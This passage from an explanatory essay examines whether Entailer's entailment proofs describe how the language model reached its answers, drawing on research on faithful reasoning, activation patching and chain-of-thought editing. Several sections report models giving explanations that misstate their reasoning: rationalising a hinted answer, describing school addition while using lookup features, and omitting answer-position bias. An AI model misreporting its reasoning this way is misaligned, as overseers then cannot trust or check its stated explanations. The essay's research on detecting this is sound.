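- **Paraphrases.** The model should also accept "Iron is one of the ingredients of steel".
- **Negation.** It should reject "Steel contains no iron". A model that tends to say yes to everything will fail here.
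- **Open questions.** It should name iron when asked which metal steel mainly consists of, without seeing the leaf.
- **Near consequences.** It should accept that a steel spoon contains iron, and its advice on sorting scrap metal should fit this.
- **Mild interference.** It should keep its verdict after an irrelevant sentence, or after a user says without giving a reason that steel is a mixture of copper and tin.

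A person, or at least a different model, should write these questions, since a model may accept its own sentences too readily. The expected answers should follow from the leaf, not from the facts. If the leaf is that desert plants crowd together and the model believes it, the model should reject "Desert plants usually grow far apart", even though that sentence is true.

A wrong answer about a consequence of a leaf could also mean that the model believes the leaf but can't draw the inference. To check, researchers could state the leaf in the prompt and ask about the consequence again. If the model still gets it wrong, the question tests its reasoning and should not count as evidence that the model doesn't believe the leaf.

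Requiring a perfect result would be too strict. A model that gives the expected answer 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all eight questions only 66% of the time. Showing the share of fitting answers next to the leaf would be better, because readers could then distinguish a verdict that held in all eight cases from one that held in five. This would take little extra computation if the program kept its quick check during the search and ran the longer one only on the winning proof. With four leaves and eight questions each, that would add 32 short queries.

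A perfect score would show that the leaf is a stable part of how the model answers, which a single yes can't show. It still would not show that the model had stored the leaf, since the model might work out the same answer every time.

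## Whether the proof describes how the model reached its answer

A model can firmly believe every leaf of a proof without having used any of them to reach its answer. Entailer produces two answers, one that its program selects by comparing proofs and one that the language model gives when asked directly. The proofs explain the program's choice well, but there is much less evidence that they explain the direct answer.

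### The program's choice

Tafjord and colleagues regard Entailer's winning proof as a faithful explanation by definition, because the program always returns the option with the best proof.

Readers can use arithmetic to check this and to predict how a changed score would affect the answer, more exactly than most explanations of a language model's output allow. In the invented armor example, the armor's proof scored 0.90 and the lantern's 0.50. If the score of "Metals conduct electricity" dropped from 0.97 to 0.52, the armor's proof would score about 0.48, and the program would return the lantern unless it found a better proof for the armor.

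Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, take the idea further by controlling the input the model receives at each step. Their DeepMind system reasons forward from supplied facts, using several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained for one task.

1. A *selection* model reads the question and the facts, and picks the facts to combine. It outputs only their labels, such as "sent 3", so it can't make up a fact.
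2. An *inference* model reads the selected facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them. The program adds this sentence to the facts.
3. A *halting* model reads the question and the new sentence, and judges whether it now knows the answer. If it does, it reads the sentence again with the answer options and picks the closest match. If it doesn't, the process starts again.

One question is what would reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system combines "a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes" with the fact that airports have runways. It then adds that more pathways usually mean less congestion, infers that more runways would reduce congestion, and picks the matching option.

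Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of a valid argument. Every statement it uses must be a supplied fact or an earlier inference, and every inference must follow from the statements selected for it. Selecting statements by label guarantees the first condition. The second depends on how well the inference model reasons, but hiding the question from that model at least prevents it from skipping the inference and answering directly.

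Entailer's model, by contrast, is given the hypothesis when it generates premises. As a safeguard, it then scores each premise, apparently without being given the hypothesis. Creswell and Shanahan's design also has a weakness, because the selection model is given the question. The model could select facts that lead to an answer it was already likely to give, and the resulting argument could still be valid.

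### The scores behind the choice

Kassner and colleagues limit their claim for REFLEX to the system as a whole, excluding the reasoning inside the language model. The same limit applies to Entailer. A proof shows that Entailer chose the armor because its scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 have a larger product than the lantern's scores, but not why the model gave "A suit of armor is made of metal" a score of 0.98. That score comes from a pass through a network with 11 billion parameters, and the proof contains no information about that computation.

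Expanding the premise replaces one unexplained score with others. If the program keeps the proof that armor is made of steel and steel is a metal, the scores of those two sentences and of the step between them need explaining instead.

A proof therefore explains less when more of the original question remains in its leaves and steps. Reducing the question of whether a penny conducts electricity to whether it is made of copper explains something, because the second question is simpler. A proof that nearly restates its conclusion explains almost nothing. For example, when Entailer supports the answer "speaking with a witness" with a premise about interviewing a witness, it chose that answer mainly because the model accepts a paraphrase of it. The proof is still faithful to the system, but it doesn't show how the network made the judgment that mattered.

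### The model's direct answer

The claim that a proof describes how the model itself reached its answer, by believing the premises and therefore giving the answer, is much stronger than the claim about the program's choice.

The written premises can't have caused the direct answer, because Entailer's model computes the direct score from the hypothesis alone, before it generates any premises. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes its steps first and can use them when it answers.

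*Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes several ways a chain of thought can relate to an answer. In a *causal chain*, the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. With a *common cause*, a hidden belief produces both, and the reasoning only rationalises that belief. In *isolation*, the answer comes straight from a memorised link to the question. Entailer's written proof and the model's direct answer can't form a causal chain. At best they have a common cause, where the knowledge that produced the premises also shaped the direct answer.

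The way the model writes premises gives little reason to assume that the proof describes how it reached its answer. The model generates support for whatever hypothesis it is given, and could do so even for the claim that rabbits have six legs, so this procedure doesn't record how it arrives at its views. Entailer's later checks remove premises that the model rejects, but a model can accept a premise without having used it. Kassner and colleagues point out that in cases like the melting ice, the explanation doesn't even fit the model's own beliefs.

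The two kinds of answer also disagree too often for one to reliably predict the other. If the 51 OBQA questions that only the direct scores got right come from the run in which both methods scored 75.2%, the results for the 500 questions must break down as follows.

| | Proof-based answer right | Proof-based answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer right** | 325 | 51 |
| **Direct answer wrong** | 51 | 73 |

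Only the 51 in the top row is a published count. The other numbers follow from the two methods' equal accuracies. By these counts, the methods gave different answers to at least 102 questions, or about a fifth. The true number could be higher, because they may have picked different wrong options on some of the 73 questions both got wrong.

Tafjord and colleagues don't specify which settings produced the 51 failures, and the estimate depends on those settings. A run with less sampling would probably have been slightly less accurate. If the proofs had scored 72.6%, as they did in TeachMe before any teaching, they would have been right where direct answering was wrong on 38 questions instead of 51. The two methods would then have disagreed on at least 89 questions, or about 18%.

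Results from Entailer's combined mode, which takes the more confident of the direct and best-proved answers, support a similar figure without assuming equal accuracy. Whenever this mode returned an answer other than the best-proved one, it must have chosen a direct answer that disagreed with the proof. That happened on 84 OBQA questions and about 79 QuaRTz questions. These counts are minimums, because they exclude any questions where the methods disagreed and the proof was more confident.

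On all these questions, the winning proof can't explain the model's direct answer because it supports a different answer. Entailer may have built a proof for the direct answer too, but that proof lost, and its score doesn't show whether it describes how the model reached that answer.

The two methods' errors overlap more than they would by chance. If two methods with 75.2% accuracy made their errors independently, exactly one would be right on about 37% of questions, but the estimate from the table is 20%. The overlap could occur because the direct answer relies on the facts in the proof, or because the same questions are easy for both methods.

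### Four requirements for a faithful explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that to describe a model's computation, an explanation must be a correct *causal abstraction*, a simplified account that identifies the important causes and how they relate. It doesn't have to include every detail. They divide this standard into four requirements, which they wrote for chains of thought but can also apply to an entailment tree.

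A statement is *causally relevant* only if replacing it with its negation changes the answer. In Entailer, replacing "A suit of armor is made of metal" with its negation should produce a score below 0.5 and eliminate that proof. Every premise, even a useless one such as "The Grand Canyon is a landscape," affects its tree's score in this way because the scores are multiplied. The program's final answer may stay the same if another proof supports it, as happened when TeachMe switched premises on the penny question. The direct answer would stay the same in any case, because the premise isn't in the model's input when it gives that answer. To test relevance for the direct answer, researchers would have to change the belief itself, and current methods of doing so have too many side effects.

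*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but a trace of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint and picked an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that answer. Entailer also works backward from a given conclusion, but it does so for every option and compares the results. Entailer's choice therefore depends on the proofs, except when it can also choose by direct score. The model's direct answer does not depend on the written proof.

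*Completeness* requires the explanation to include all the critical causes. The winning tree leaves out the proofs of the other options and the candidates the program discarded, although a log of the search could supply them. It also leaves out whatever produced the scores.

A tree of statements about steel and magnets cannot show some of the things that influence a model. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues discuss, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for new questions, but their explanations never mentioned it. Entailer should avoid this bias because it scores each hypothesis separately, without a list of options. But the wording of a hypothesis could still influence the model without the tree showing it.

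*Soundness* requires the reasoning to be correct by the relevant standard, such as logic. Barez and colleagues say that faithfulness doesn't strictly require this, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also describe the four requirements as jointly necessary. This matters for entailment trees because Entailer and TREEWISE discard steps they classify as invalid. Discarding these steps improves the argument but could make the proof a less accurate description of the model's reasoning. Suppose a model concludes that plants are the source of tomatoes because plants are the source of food and tomatoes are food. If filtering replaces this invalid reasoning with a valid argument, the proof will misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

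Barez and colleagues also consider the objection that faithfulness is too strict a standard, since an explanation can be useful without describing how the model reached its answer. For example, a doctor can check a diagnosis against textbook reasoning even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case in its training data. Barez and colleagues reply that such an explanation may lead to too much trust and hide errors that could be found only by examining the real computation. Both points apply to an entailment proof. A reader can check whether the premises support this answer, but can't assume that the model will answer the next question for similar reasons.

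### Intermediate facts inside the network

A model can use an intermediate fact without writing it down. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method breaks the network's activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimates how the features influence one another.

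Features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To check this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the intermediate fact had affected the answer, even though the word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the text.

An entailment tree for this answer would have "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" as its premises. It would correctly describe an important part of the computation but omit a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues found operating alongside the one through Texas.

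The same research includes a case where a model's plausible explanation was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that resemble a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

A tree could prove that 36 plus 59 is 95 from the statements that 30 plus 50 is 80, that 6 plus 9 is 15, and that 80 plus 15 is 95. The model would accept all three statements, and the argument is valid, but it leaves out the lookup features that helped produce the answer. The arithmetic proof looks just as good as the one about Dallas, and researchers could tell the difference only by examining the network.

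These results come from particular prompts in a model very different from Entailer's T5. They show that a proof's intermediate facts can correspond to steps inside a network, but not how often they do.

### Replacing a step inside the network

*Activation patching* can test such a correspondence on many examples. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a set of numbers for every token, called *activations*, which later layers can use. In patching, researchers copy some activations from one run of the model into another and record how this affects the answer.

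Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used it to test whether a model relies on the steps in its chain of thought. Each question requires a chain of two to six lookups in a list of facts about made-up names, so the model can't know the answers from training.

Here is an invented question of this type. The list says that Blick's mentor is Torv and that Torv's rival is Senna, and the question asks for the rival of Blick's mentor. The model writes "Torv" as its first step and then answers "Senna". The list also says that the rival of someone called Drun is Pell. The test goes like this:

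1. Change the list so that Blick's mentor is Drun, and run the model again. It now writes "Drun" as its first step.
2. Save the activations at the tokens where it wrote "Drun".
3. Return to the original run and put the saved activations in place of those for "Torv", at one layer of the network. The text still reads "Torv".
4. Let the model continue, and see whether it answers "Pell".

The researchers count the step as used only if the answer changes to this predicted target. If the model gives a third name, the patch may have just disrupted the model. Many earlier tests measured only whether performance got worse, so they couldn't distinguish these two outcomes.

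In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, 76.9% of 851 patches at layer 8 produced the predicted answer. Putting the same activations at random positions produced it only about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never produced it. To estimate an upper limit, the researchers patched the original fact in the prompt and let the model write its reasoning again, which produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. They reported that the effect of the stated steps was about 96% of that limit, although the rounded figures give about 93%.

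The researchers compared this with the usual method, which is to edit the text. In the example, they would replace "Torv" with "Drun" in the model's written reasoning, delete what follows, and let the model continue. Editing produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Among the matched cases, the answer changed only when the researchers edited the text in 111 and only when they patched the activations in 14.

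Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning. But part of the gap between the text editing and patching scores may arise because patching is a weaker intervention. Editing changes the word at every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves traces of the original word in the layers below, where they can still affect later tokens. The score for text editing was also higher than the 83% that the researchers treat as the upper limit for patching. They acknowledge that the two tests give the model different information.

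Qwen3-4B's results stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of lookups. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. The model's text-editing score was 9 to 19 points higher throughout. It seems to have relied less on its written steps as the problems got harder, though this result comes from only 120 usable runs out of 250.

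The experiment covers one artificial task and two small models from the same family. The task also strongly favors using the written steps, since the model can't recall the answers and may have difficulty doing six lookups at once. Questions about magnets and armor are different, because the model may already have learned the answers.

### The same model on a different task

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, also tested Qwen3-4B and found no measurable reliance on its chain of thought. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, then measured how far the log probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning.

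For each layer, they combine the two results into an index:

index = max(0, *D*₁ − *D*₀) ÷ (*D*₁ + *D*₀)

Here *D*₁ is the fall from patching the reasoning and *D*₀ is the fall from patching the control tokens. For example, falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when both falls are tiny, because noise would dominate the result.

Averaged over all layers, the index for Qwen3-4B was 0.0000 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. The highest average for any model was 0.1230. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained for reasoning, scored 0.0820, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065.

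A score of zero for Qwen3-4B is compatible with the 76.9% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found, because their percentage comes from a layer where patching worked well, while the index is an average over every layer. More importantly, the tasks differ. A typical StrategyQA question is whether Aristotle used a laptop, which a model could answer from memory without working through the dates. A chain of thought may therefore be essential for an invented lookup but have little effect on the answer to a general knowledge question.

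The index can also be zero when the reasoning matters. If patching the control tokens does as much damage as patching the reasoning tokens, the formula gives zero, however large the damage is. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also mention that the model may already have copied what it needs from the reasoning tokens to other positions by the time they patch a later layer.

The published results also deserve some caution. The models phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical values in every column of the main table, which looks like a copying error. The researchers show detailed StrategyQA results for only 20 questions per model.

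On grade-school maths problems, the index tended to be higher when a problem needed several arithmetic steps. This fits an argument Barez and colleagues discuss, that models have to rely on written steps when a task is too hard to do without them. The OBQA questions don't seem to be that hard for Entailer's model, which was right just as often without a proof as with one, so there is no sign that it needed the premises to find the answers.

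### Editing a checklist

The experiments in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) are closer to entailment systems because the model has to write its reasoning in a fixed structure. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, it first marks each item of a rubric true or false and then gives a score. A simple rule determines what the score should be, so if all the items are true and someone changes an item worth three points to false, the score should fall by three.

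The researchers corrected these structures where the model had got them wrong, introduced errors where it had got them right, and then asked the model for a new decision. They tested twelve open models, with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four tasks. The percentages below are averages over all twelve, calculated from each model's published scores.

| Task | What the model writes first | Decision matches before the edit | Decision matches both before and after |
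|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | A true-or-false rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | A trace of the program's steps | 46% | 23% |

On every task, some decisions matched the model's own structure but no longer matched after the structure was edited. In the clearest example, the program outputs predicted by Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own traces 74% of the time, but they matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models compute the result directly from the program and make little use of the trace.

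A model can be right to ignore an edit. If someone inserts an error into a correct trace, a model that goes back to the program will get the right output but fail the test, because the test measures whether the decision follows the trace, not whether it is correct. The researchers told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it anyway, but this had little consistent effect.

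Training the models to follow edits worked better on some tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the share of grades that matched both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73%. But on factual claims, the same kind of training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% while its score for following edits stayed at about 30%. A model can evidently become more accurate and agree more often with its own reasoning without depending more on that reasoning.

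The models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This is discouraging for systems like TeachMe, where a user corrects a faulty proof to get a better answer.

In a further experiment, the model had to pass its rubric, query or trace to an outside program, which applied the rule and made the final decision. In most cases this reduced the gap between the two kinds of match to less than three percentage points. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because the paper gives two starting gaps for Qwen3-8B on factual claims, 41 points in its main results and 63 in this experiment.

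In Entailer, too, a language model supplies the parts and a program computes the result, so Somov and colleagues' experiment supports the defence of Entailer as a system. If someone changes a premise's score, the program has to use the new score and can't fall back on an answer chosen earlier. But the program replaces the model's own decision, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have decided in the same way on its own.

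### Testing an entailment proof directly

Nobody seems to have published an activation-level test of an entailment proof. The experiments on chains of thought and checklists give a reason not to treat agreement between a proof and a direct answer as evidence that one produced the other. Their percentages don't apply to Entailer, because the models in those experiments had the reasoning in their input when they answered, while Entailer's model has no premises in its input when it gives a direct score.

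The model has the premises in its input when it scores an entailment step, so activation patching could be used there almost unchanged. Researchers could give the model the step from "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity" to "A suit of armor conducts electricity". They would then replace the activations for "metal" in the first premise with those for "wood". If the model relies on the premises, the entailment score should fall. If the score stays high, the model may be judging the step mainly by its conclusion, a shortcut that Entailer's training data could have encouraged.

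Testing the direct answer would be more like the experiment on Dallas. The researchers would ask whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, without supplying any premises, and look in the network for a representation of the fact that armor is made of metal. They would replace it with the representation of a different material and see whether the answer changed. They should also replace something the proof treats as irrelevant, such as the armor's age, which should not change the answer.

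A yes-or-no question is a poor choice for this test, because a patch that merely disrupts the model can also switch its answer from yes to no. Questions with many possible answers would be better, because researchers could then use the proof to predict a particular new answer. For example, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento. If researchers have to use yes-or-no questions, they should include cases where the patch ought to turn a no into a yes.

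A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that networks often have several routes to the same answer, and that another can take over when researchers block one. So the model might normally use the fact that armor is made of metal and still answer yes without it, perhaps because it has also learned that knights should avoid thunderstorms.
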